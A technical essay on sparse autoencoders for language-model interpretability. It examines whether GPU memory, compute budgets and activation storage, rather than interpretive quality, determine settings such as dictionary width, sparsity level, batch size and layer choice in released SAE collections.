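# Do hardware limits set the hyperparameters of interpretability methods?

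## Sparse autoencoders and what it means for hardware to set their parameters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can name. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behavior from its inner workings. Before training an SAE, researchers have to choose several settings, called hyperparameters, including how many parts the SAE may learn, how many of them may be active at once, how much data goes into each training step, and which layer of the model to study. Several of these require more memory and computation as they grow, so researchers may choose them to fit a graphics card rather than to get the best explanations.

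### What an SAE takes apart

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each block reads a running total, the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far, and adds its own result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this total the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one place in the network, for example in the residual stream after layer 12. Its length, $d$, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

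Examining the entries of an activation one by one reveals little. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features, or concepts, than the activation has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect deliberately by training tiny networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it represented more of them, along directions that were no longer perpendicular. This caused interference, so one active feature looked like faint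 activity in its neighbors.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Two features, each either on (1) or off (0), share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder reads the first feature from the positive part of $h$ and the second from the negative part. It fails only when both are on, because $h$ is then 0, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, the decoder fails with probability $p^2$ and recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance. This share is 0.99 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.67 at $p = 0.25$. The best linear decoder recovers half the variance whatever $p$ is. Storing both features in one number therefore works only if the features are rare and the decoder is nonlinear, and an SAE relies on both conditions to separate them.

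### The equations

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic SAE as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

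$x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The vector $z$ has $M$ entries, one per latent, and $M$ is called the dictionary size, or width. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the $M$ rows of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what one latent responds to, and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each latent's firing threshold. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $i$ in activation space, and $z_i$ is its firing strength. The SAE subtracts the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation before encoding and adds it back when decoding. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the firing strengths, weighted by $\lambda$.

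The ratio $M/d$ is the expansion factor. Both matrices have $M \times d$ entries, which is how dictionary size comes to weigh on memory.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which documents Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, uses the word "latents" for the learned entries of the dictionary, to distinguish them from the features that the model is supposed to contain. A developer chooses the number of latents, $M$, but nobody knows how many features the model has. The collection's roughly 30 million latents probably overlap a good deal.

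As a toy example, let $d = 2$ and $M = 4$, with latent directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Let the encoder rows equal those directions, let $b_{\text{pre}}$ be zero and let every entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ be −0.1. Suppose latent 1 fires on French text and latent 4 on recipes. For the activation (3.1, −2.1), the four latents are 3.0, −2.2, −3.2 and 2.0 before the ReLU, so $z$ = (3, 0, 0, 2) after it. The decoder computes 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, −1) = (3, −2), which is close to the original, and a person can read the token as part of a French recipe. The squared error is 0.02 and the firing strengths add up to 5, so with $\lambda$ = 0.01 the loss is 0.07. Because latents 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, their concepts would cancel in a token that carried both equally, and the dictionary would miss them.

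### Four choices, and three ways to enforce sparsity

Dictionary size has the widest range of the four. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries from 512 latents (an expansion factor of 1) to 131,072 (a factor of 256), and analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 in detail.

Batch size is the number of activations in one training step. Gemma Scope uses 4,096. Batches come from an activation buffer, which stores activations from many texts. The developer shuffles the buffer so that activations from neighboring tokens do not stay together.

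The sparsity level, L0, is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The token in the toy example has two active latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives the usual range as 20 to 200.

The choice of layer determines which features a sparse autoencoder can find. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4 because they expected a late layer to contain many features without yet being specialized for predicting the next token.

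The penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ controls L0 only indirectly, and training can also lower it by shrinking every firing strength toward zero. Three later designs act on L0 directly. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each token. With $k$ = 1 in the toy example, the reconstruction would keep French and lose the recipe.

BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a whole batch. It keeps the $Bk$ largest values across the batch's $B$ tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. Whether a latent fires on a token then also depends on the other tokens in the batch. Developers remove this dependence after training by switching to one fixed threshold, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

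JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each latent its own threshold. Values above the threshold pass unchanged and the rest become zero, while the penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths. Because this count changes in whole steps, it provides no gradient for training, so the method uses an approximate gradient in a narrow window around each threshold. The developer sets the penalty weight $\lambda$ and learns the resulting L0 only after training. Reaching a particular L0 therefore takes compute-intensive tuning, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), whereas developers set L0 directly in TopK and BatchTopK. With JumpReLU, how precisely a developer can choose the sparsity level depends partly on how many training runs the compute budget allows.

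### How researchers score a dictionary

No single number measures how good an SAE is. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for one and found nothing satisfactory. Researchers use several partial measures instead.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of always guessing the average activation. Explained variance (EV) is one minus the FVU. If the average activation in the toy example were zero, that guess would have a squared error of 14.02, and the FVU on that token would be 0.02/14.02, about 0.1%. TopK with $k$ = 1 would give an FVU of about 31%.

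A second measure is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. Some papers report the increase in loss, while others report "loss recovered", a scale on which 1 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction can score high on this scale. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

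Sparse probing tests whether the dictionary isolates a concept the researcher chose in advance, such as sentiment. Karvonen and colleagues pick the one, two or five latents whose activations differ most between positive and negative examples, then fit a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy means a few latents capture the concept.

In automated explanation scoring, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires, writes a description, and uses it to predict which new passages will make the latent fire. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. A description can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which an earlier version of the method gave the description "stop" a high score.

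Karvonen and colleagues define a score for a failure called absorption. For example, a latent for words that start with S may fire on nearly all such words but not on a few, because more specific latents fire on those instead. Two related faults are splitting, in which a general latent divides into narrower ones, and hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents blends correlated features into one. A latent that has stopped firing altogether is dead, and the memory it uses is wasted.

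Some of these scores do not separate good SAEs from bad ones very well. Shi and colleagues report a control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who froze parts of an SAE at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained only the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated explanation, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 on probing with a single latent, against 0.72. If changing a setting does not change such a score, the score may be too insensitive to show the setting's effect.

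### Three senses of "hardware-driven"

In the plainest sense, hardware sets a parameter when a developer uses the largest value the hardware allows. For example, a developer doubles the dictionary size until the training program runs out of memory, then keeps the last size that ran.

Hardware also sets parameters in a second sense, in which nothing runs out but the developer has to choose how best to divide a fixed amount of computation. A wider dictionary then means fewer training tokens or fewer layers. Gao and colleagues distinguish training to the lowest error reachable with a given amount of computation from training until the error stops falling. They call the first "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because people want the latents and have little use for the reconstruction itself. The Gemma Scope collection also seems to divide a fixed amount of computation. It has dictionaries of about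 16,000 latents at every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, but dictionaries of about a million at only three layers of each.

In the third sense, inheritance, the developer copies a value from an earlier project that did face a limit. Copying is common. For example, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a study of models that control robots, takes its fitting procedure from Anthropic's 2024 work on a large language model. It uses four latents per activation dimension, with a target of about 50 active at a time in its main runs. A copied procedure is hardware-driven only if a limit shaped the original, and the developer who copies it may not know whether one did.

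Cheaper hardware would affect each case differently. A hard limit rises as soon as a bigger GPU is available. Settings that divide a budget shift gradually, and one may even fall as another rises. A copied value stays the same until somebody reconsiders it.

In contrast to all of these cases, developers sometimes choose a value because it gives better interpretations. For one of its models, the robot study fitted dictionaries at layers 12, 22 and 30 of 36 and reported layer 22, where the latents could be labeled with the most concepts. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which studies models that outline structures in medical images, compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. It chose 16 because 8 gave broad, blurred latents and 32 gave split latents and many dead ones. Even in these cases, hardware may have limited which values were tried. The *Med-SegLens* comparison, for example, doesn't show how a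 factor of 256 would perform.

The same test applies to all these cases. Hardware limits bias the findings only if a developer with unlimited memory and computation would choose a different value and the findings would change as a result. If the developer would use a wider autoencoder but the findings would stay the same, the limit is harmless. If the findings depend on a value that the developer would have chosen anyway, hardware did not cause that dependence.

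Evidence about why developers chose their settings comes from what they write and how closely those settings match their hardware. Finding out whether a setting affects the findings takes experiments that change it and keep the others fixed. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) does this by training a separate SAE for every model, layer and dictionary size, with the same architecture and sparsity protocol, so that differences in unlearning (the removal of chosen knowledge from a model) come mainly from dictionary size.

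Holding everything else fixed is difficult, though. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same number of tokens, but Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries need more tokens before they stop improving. A wide SAE in such a comparison may therefore look worse than it would with unlimited computation, which is the condition the test assumes.

A developer with unlimited hardware would still have to limit the width of an SAE, and would need a reason other than reconstruction error for choosing that limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate direction for each, but would explain nothing.

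## Cost accounting: what each setting takes in memory, computation and storage

### Memory for one training step

Simple arithmetic gives a first idea of how wide a dictionary one GPU can train. With $M$ latents and activations of length $d$, the encoder and decoder matrices hold $2Md$ numbers between them. During training the GPU also stores a gradient for each of these weights, which indicates how to change the weight to reduce the loss. Adam, the usual training algorithm, adds two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. That makes $8Md$ numbers. The encoder also computes a pre-activation (the value before ReLU or TopK) for every latent and every token, so a batch of $B$ activations adds a table of $BM$ numbers. At 32 bits, or four bytes, per number, one training step needs at least

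$$4\,(8Md + BM)\ \text{bytes}.$$

Gemma 2 2B has activations of length $d$ = 2,304. With a batch of 4,096 and 1,048,576 latents, the weights, gradients and averages need 72 GiB (a GiB is $2^{30}$ bytes) and the pre-activations need 16 GiB. The total of 88 GiB is too much for an 80 GB GPU. With 16,384 latents, these fall to 1.125 GiB for the weights, gradients and averages and 0.25 GiB for the pre-activations.

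Real training programs need more than this minimum. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a peak of 49.57 GiB on one 80 GB H100 GPU for 262,144 latents at the same activation length and batch size, where the formula gives 22 GiB. The gap equals about seven more tables the size of the pre-activations, so the program probably held several such intermediate results at once. A version that recomputed the widest of them in pieces, instead of storing them, fit 524,288 latents in 56.32 GiB. A million latents did not fit at 32 bits with either version, but did fit at lower precision.

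With a fixed amount of memory, increasing the width reduces the largest batch that fits. Once $B$ exceeds $8d$, about 18,400 in this example, the pre-activations take more memory than everything else in the formula combined. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 for most of their experiments. At that batch size, the pre-activations for their largest dictionary, of 16 million latents, would need about 8 TiB at 32 bits (a TiB is 1,024 GiB). They split this SAE 512 ways and report that pre-activations accounted for much of the memory.

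The memory of one GPU therefore doesn't limit developers to a small dictionary on a model like Gemma 2 2B. Training 16,384 latents takes under 2% of an H100's memory by the formula, or about 4% if the overhead that chanind-goodfire measured shrinks in proportion to width. Running the language model on the same GPU takes about another 5 GB for its weights, which still leaves room for a dictionary many times wider.

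### What multiplies the cost

Dictionaries are more likely to be small because of how many a project trains, and for how long. At 262,144 latents and full precision, chanind-goodfire measured 0.1787 seconds per step. Training on 500 million tokens takes about 122,000 steps, which at that speed is six hours on one GPU.

Following a computation through the whole model requires many such runs. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and Lieberum and colleagues placed SAEs at three sites in each: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after both. Training SAEs at five sparsity levels for each of these 78 sites means training 390 SAEs, which would take 98 days on the H100. Raising the training data to 8 billion tokens, the amount used for most widths in Gemma Scope, would increase the time to more than four years. Cutting the dictionaries to 16,384 latents would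 then bring it back to roughly 100 days.

Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. Its developers used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 took. They trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens and those with a million latents on 16 billion, so a dictionary 64 times as wide took about 256 times as much computation. Judging by these numbers, hardware limits width mostly through a fixed computation budget.

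### Computation, and why sparsity costs little

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divide a training step into six computations. Two are the forward passes of the encoder and the decoder. The other four compute gradients for the decoder weights, the latents, the encoder weights and the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$. Done in full, each of the six involves every entry of an $M \times d$ matrix once per token, with one multiplication and one addition. A step therefore takes

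$$6 \times 2Md \times B = 12MdB\ \text{operations}.$$

Most of this work is multiplication by zero, because only $k$ of the $M$ latents are active on a given token. Gao and colleagues wrote kernels, small GPU programs for a single operation, that skip the zeros. To reconstruct an activation, the decoder needs only the $k$ columns for the active latents. The backward pass then computes gradients only for those columns, the active latents, and their rows of the encoder matrix. Four of the six computations thus shrink from $2Md$ operations per token to $2kd$. The bias gradient takes less computation for a different reason. Since all tokens share one bias, the program can add up the pre-activation gradients over the batch and multiply by the encoder matrix once, instead of once per token.

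The encoder forward pass stays dense, because finding the strongest latents requires computing all of them. If the other five of six equal parts of the computation shrink to almost nothing, the step takes about one-sixth as much computation, which is the theoretical limit Gao and colleagues give. At their largest scales, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs, though theirs also included other improvements, such as merging operations to move less data.

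Their remedy for dead latents is an extra loss term that trains them to predict the reconstruction error. It adds only about 10% to the computation because it reuses the encoder pass. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* that most earlier work on efficiency concentrated on the decoder. The encoder's computation still grows in proportion to $Md$, and Mudide and colleagues try to reduce it by sending each activation to one of several smaller SAEs.

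L0 has little effect on the operation count. The four sparse computations take $8kd$ operations per token in total, compared with $2Md$ for the encoder pass. With 100 active latents, they add 0.3% to the encoder's operations at a width of 131,072 and 2.4% at 16,384. Without sparse kernels, L0 has no effect on the count, because dense multiplication processes the zeros too.

Operation counts overstate the sparse method's advantage, however, because GPUs multiply dense matrices very fast and are much slower at collecting scattered columns. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, timed both ways of running a decoder on activations of length 2,048. Sparse decoding was faster only below about 20 active latents at an expansion factor of 8, 50 at a factor of 16 and 100 at a factor of 32. At a factor of 32, sparse decoding with 100 active latents therefore took as long as dense multiplication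 over all 65,536 latents, or about 650 times as long per latent. Other kernels may be faster, and these timings come from a model whose latents write to several layers. The timings suggest that a high L0 can remove much of the saving from sparse kernels. It need not make decoding slower than the dense method, because the developer can always return to dense multiplication, and Draye and colleagues' software switches between the two automatically.

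Hardware gives developers a mild reason to prefer a low L0 in a single-layer SAE. Trying several values of L0 takes much more computation than using a high one, because each value needs its own training run.

### Storing activations or generating them again

SAEs train on activations, which take far more storage than text. A token of text takes a few bytes, but its activation at one site in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, or about 14 kilobytes at 32 bits per entry. In general, activations with $d$ entries take $4Td$ bytes per site for $T$ tokens. For Gemma 2 9B and 8 billion tokens, this is 104 TiB, close to the figure of about 100 TiB that Lieberum and colleagues report. Storing activations for all sites and layers of both smaller Gemma 2 models took about 17 PiB. Storage doesn't depend on dictionary size, so a wide SAE needs no more disk space for activations than a narrow one unless it trains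 on more tokens.

The alternative is to run the language model again for each SAE. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 18 billion operations per token for Gemma 2 9B. By the formula above, training the SAE on that token takes 0.7 billion operations with 16,384 latents and 5.6 billion with 131,072. The forward pass and the training step take equal computation at around 420,000 latents. With fewer latents, generating the activations takes more computation than training on them, at least for a late layer. For an early layer, the developer can stop the forward pass partway, which reduces the computation needed.

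If a developer generates fresh activations for every SAE, going from 131,072 latents to 16,384 reduces total computation by only about a fifth, which further weakens the case for small dictionaries. Dictionary width makes a large difference to total computation only when the activations are already on disk or many SAEs share one pass through the model.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They write that generating activations during training would still be better if disk space is strictly limited, disks are slow, or the developer knows the settings in advance. They preferred storage because it let them vary sparsity separately from other settings and retrain whenever they liked.

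Smaller groups face the same trade-off. Draye and colleagues found that reading stored activations was faster than computing them, so storing them saves time if they are reused enough. The activations for 300 million tokens at all 16 layers of a model with about a billion parameters took up about 20 TB. The group compressed them to around 4 TB by rounding each number to 8 bits and then applying a standard compression method. The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%, so saving disk space can change the data an SAE learns from.

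For the largest models, even one pass takes substantial computation and storage. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Activations from a single layer for three billion tokens took up about 33 TB after compression. Eight GPUs together processed 14,000 tokens per second, so the job would take six hours on 80 GPUs. Recording more layers in the same pass adds hardly any arithmetic, but it multiplies the data that has to leave the GPUs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in its system, collecting every layer multiplies the network bandwidth needed by the number of layers in the model. The choice of layer therefore has little effect on resource use, while recording more layers takes much more bandwidth and disk space.

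### Batch size and throughput

For a fixed number of training tokens, batch size changes how quickly the hardware performs the operations in the formula, but not how many there are.

One reason is arithmetic intensity, the amount of arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves. In every step, the chip copies the SAE's weights from main memory into a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, then uses each weight once per token in the batch. Doubling the batch therefore doubles the arithmetic done per copy, which Lieberum and colleagues found useful for large SAEs.

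For small SAEs, the bottleneck is the transfer of activations from the host computer to the chip. The amount of data depends on $B$ and $d$ but not on $M$, so a narrower dictionary shortens the computation but not the transfer. Lieberum and colleagues processed one batch for a dictionary of 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight Google TPUv3 chips, using about 50.8% of the chips' maximum arithmetic rate. A batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B takes 56 MiB, so loading one every 45 milliseconds requires 1.2 GiB per second. The developers give a similar figure, more than 1 GiB per second of disk reading for a single SAE on that model. A dictionary of 16,384 latents needs an eighth of the arithmetic, so keeping the chips equally busy would require nearly 10 GiB per second. Below some width, the transfer limits the speed and a smaller dictionary saves no time.

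Lieberum and colleagues dealt with this by letting several training jobs share one data server. The server keeps a buffer of batches and replaces the oldest ones as it reads new data from disk. Jobs run at different speeds, partly because their dictionaries differ in width, and a slow job that misses batches may have to wait for the server's next pass through the data to get them. As a result, the SAEs were not all trained on the same data, or in the same order. The developers considered the efficiency well worth this, but comparisons between Gemma Scope dictionaries aren't perfectly controlled.

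Batch size also matters when a developer trains an SAE on several chips. In data parallelism, each chip holds a full copy of the SAE and processes part of the batch. The chips then add up their gradients, which contain $2Md$ numbers regardless of batch size. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds some of the latents and processes the whole batch. The chips then combine their partial reconstructions, which contain $Bd$ numbers. For 131,072 latents and a batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B, the gradients take 3.5 GiB and the reconstructions 56 MiB. But tensor parallelism requires every chip to receive the entire batch from the host. Lieberum and colleagues therefore used data parallelism for their 16,384-latent SAEs and tensor parallelism for wider ones. They recommend using the least data parallelism that keeps the transfer from the host slightly faster than the computation.

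With TopK, chips that each hold some of the latents must compare values to find the $k$ strongest overall. JumpReLU avoids this step because each latent has its own threshold. To benefit from parallelism, Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens, compared with about 2,048 or 4,096 in earlier projects. The larger batches reduced the relative overhead of communication.

### Latents that write to many layers

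Memory, computation and storage requirements grow much faster when one dictionary spans the whole model. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but its sparse latents predict an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. A concept that persists through the model then needs only one latent, which shortens the resulting explanations.

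Suppose the language model has $L$ layers and the CLT has $F$ latents for each. Latents at the first layer need $L$ decoder matrices, latents at the second need $L - 1$, and latents at the last need one. Together with $L$ encoder matrices, the number of parameters is

$$Fd\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right),$$

compared with $2FdL$ for a separate transcoder at each layer. The second term grows with the square of $L$, and so does the computation if the program multiplies every matrix in full.

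Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on Llama-3.2-1B, with 16 layers and 65,536 latents per layer. Its 16 encoder and 136 decoder matrices contain about 20 billion parameters, while the model being studied has roughly one billion. Separate transcoders for each layer would have 4.3 billion in total. At 32 bits, the CLT's weights, gradients and the optimizer's running averages would fill 304 GiB. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, with the latents divided among the GPUs.

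The computation required rises steeply for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents in total on a billion tokens of Gemma 2 2B would take 210 H100-hours. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours, about 18 times as much. The additional latents and tokens account for a factor of 7.5. Longer activations and the larger number of layers to write to each add a further factor of about 1.6. By the formula, these CLTs would have roughly 67 billion and 400 billion parameters, so neither could train on a single GPU at any reasonable precision.

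Sparse kernels help more here than in an ordinary SAE, because decoders make up most of the model. With them, computation grows roughly in proportion to $L$, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope. The kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, so the developers also split the decoder weights across many devices. Multi-layer dictionaries still required far more resources than single-layer ones, and the developers trained CLTs for only the two smallest of their five models.

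Ameisen and colleagues did not use sparse kernels. One obstacle is that JumpReLU's approximate gradient also reaches some inactive latents, which the kernels would skip. They think skipping these latents may not matter but haven't tested it. Their chips also have to combine partial predictions for every layer, which takes $L$ times the network bandwidth of separate transcoders.

L0 also matters more in a CLT, because each active latent may write to many layers. In the Llama run, L0 fell below 100 after a third of the training, which was low enough to make sparse decoding worthwhile. A much higher L0 would remove that benefit for the largest part of the model.

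The table lists the main settings with the resources they use.

| Setting | Main resource | How the cost scales |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size ($M$) | GPU memory, computation | In proportion to $M$; no effect on stored activations |
| Batch size ($B$) | GPU memory | Pre-activations grow as $BM$; larger batches use the hardware more efficiently |
| L0 ($k$) | Computation | In proportion to $k$ in the sparse operations; no effect with dense multiplication |
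| Number of L0 values tried | Computation | One training run per value; runs can share stored activations |
| Training tokens ($T$) | Computation, storage | In proportion to $T$ |
| Which layer | Generating activations | Somewhat more for later layers |
| Number of sites, with separate SAEs | Computation, storage | In proportion to the number of sites |
| Layers in one CLT ($L$) | GPU memory, computation | Parameters grow as $L^2$; computation as $L^2$, or roughly as $L$ with sparse kernels |

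## What developers say, and which settings the released dictionaries share

If a total budget limits dictionaries more than the memory of one GPU does, the collections developers have released should show evidence of this. Two of the seven largest are for proprietary models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on GPT-4.

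The other five are for models that anyone can download. Lieberum and colleagues built Gemma Scope for Gemma 2, and McDougall and colleagues built Gemma Scope 2 for the five sizes of Gemma 3. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers Llama-3.1-8B, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team, 2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a separate collection for versions of Qwen3 tuned to follow instructions.

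In the table, K and M stand for thousands and millions of latents, and most of the counts are rounded powers of two. The expansion factors are for the residual stream. A dash means the developers gave no figure when describing their training setup.

| Release | Models | Layers and sites | Dictionary size | Expansion factor | L0 | Batch size | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer, residual stream | 1M, 4M, 34M | Undisclosed | Under 300 | — | — |
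| GPT-4 SAEs | GPT-4 | Five sixths of the way through, residual stream | Up to 16M | Undisclosed | Several values | 131,072 for most runs | 40 billion for the 16M SAE |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | All layers and three sites for 2B and 9B; three layers for 27B | 16K to 1M | 4.6 to 455 | Several values | 4,096 | 4 to 16 billion |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | All layers, four sites | 32K, 128K | 8, 32 | 50 | — | — |
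| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M to 27B | All layers, three sites; more variants at four layers | 16K to 1M | 3.0 to 1,638 | 10 to 150 | 4,096 | — |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All layers, residual stream | 32K to 128K | 16, 64 | 50, 100 | — | — |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | All layers and three sites for 1.7B and 4B; layers 0–8 for 8B | 16K, 65K | 6.4 to 32 | 80, 160 | 20,480 | 5 to 9 billion |

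### The reasons developers give

The next table sorts the developers' reasons. "Cost" covers computation, memory and time. "Quality" covers any expectation that a choice would produce better latents or make the dictionaries more useful for research.

| Release | Dictionary size | L0 | Batch size | Layers and sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs | None | Quality | None | Cost and quality |
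| GPT-4 SAEs | Quality | None | Cost | Quality |
| Gemma Scope | Quality, for the range of widths at one layer per model | None | None | Quality |
| Llama Scope | Quality | None | None | Quality |
| Gemma Scope 2 | None | None | None | Quality |
| Qwen-Scope | Quality, for the widest dictionaries only | None | None | None |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | None | None | None | Quality; cost implied for the 8B model |

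None of the seven groups gives the computing resources required as its reason for a dictionary size. Those that explain a width say they wanted more latents or a range of sizes. Gao and colleagues expected a model as capable as GPT-4 to need a very large dictionary. He, Shu and colleagues say that studying feature splitting and very rare features takes dictionaries of several sizes. These reasons don't explain why one series stops at 16 million latents and the other at 131,072. Limited computing resources may well have set both stopping points and gone unmentioned because readers would take them for granted.

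Developers are more open about compute limits when they discuss how long they trained. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for their widest SAE, which had 34 million latents, to minimize loss within a fixed compute budget. About 65% of its latents were dead at the end of training, compared with 35% in the 4M dictionary and 2% in the 1M one. The widest SAE therefore had roughly 12 million working latents and the 4M dictionary had 2.7 million, so an eightfold increase in width brought a little over four times as many working latents. The group expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents.

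Gao and colleagues also ran short of computation, and they kept the width of their 16M SAE but gave up training time. They could not train it until its error stopped falling, so they left it out of their main series of fully trained SAEs. They also report that many latents, especially in GPT-4, still fire on mixed concepts, and they think better techniques and greater scale, in both latents and tokens, might solve this. With unlimited hardware they would presumably have trained longer and perhaps wider. This meets the first half of the test for a hardware bias, that the developer would have chosen differently, but it doesn't show whether the findings would have changed.

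Templeton and colleagues chose where to place their SAEs partly to save compute. Their first reason for using the residual stream is that it is smaller than the MLP layer, "making SAE training and inference computationally cheaper". In many transformers the MLP's hidden layer is about four times as wide as the residual stream, so a dictionary with the same number of features would need about four times as many weights. (Anthropic has not published the dimensions of Claude 3 Sonnet.) Their second reason is cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over the outputs of several layers. The residual stream adds those outputs together, so an SAE trained there should be more likely to find the whole feature. For this reason, they might well have chosen the residual stream even with unlimited hardware. They chose the middle layer for a reason unrelated to compute, which was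 that they expected to find interesting, abstract features there.

Gao and colleagues are the only developers who give a reason for their batch size. They chose it for parallelism in the GPT-4 project, so hardware led them to use a larger batch, 32 times the 4,096 used for Gemma Scope. A developer with one GPU would not have had this reason to use such a large batch.

He, Shu and colleagues are the most explicit about a shortage of equipment. They generated activations during training instead of storing them, "due to these infrastructure constraints", and used 16-bit numbers to save memory. With their method, a single A100 GPU can train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model, but they note that training a second dictionary at the same site requires generating the same activations again. Their release, Llama Scope, has two widths and one value of L0 at each site. Gemma Scope, whose developers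 stored their activations, has seven widths at one layer of each of the two smaller models, and several values of L0 for each width. We would expect this difference if the computation needed to generate activations limited the number of variants, though Google DeepMind probably also had far more computation available than a university group.

### Fixed widths and fixed expansion factors

McDougall and colleagues offer the same dictionary sizes for a model with 270 million parameters as for one with 27 billion. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so the expansion factor shrinks as the model grows.

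| Model | Activation length | Expansion factor at 16,384 latents | At 262,144 | At 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 25.6 | 410 | 1,638 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 14.2 | 228 | 910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 6.4 | 102 | 410 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 4.3 | 68 | 273 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 3.0 | 49 | 195 |

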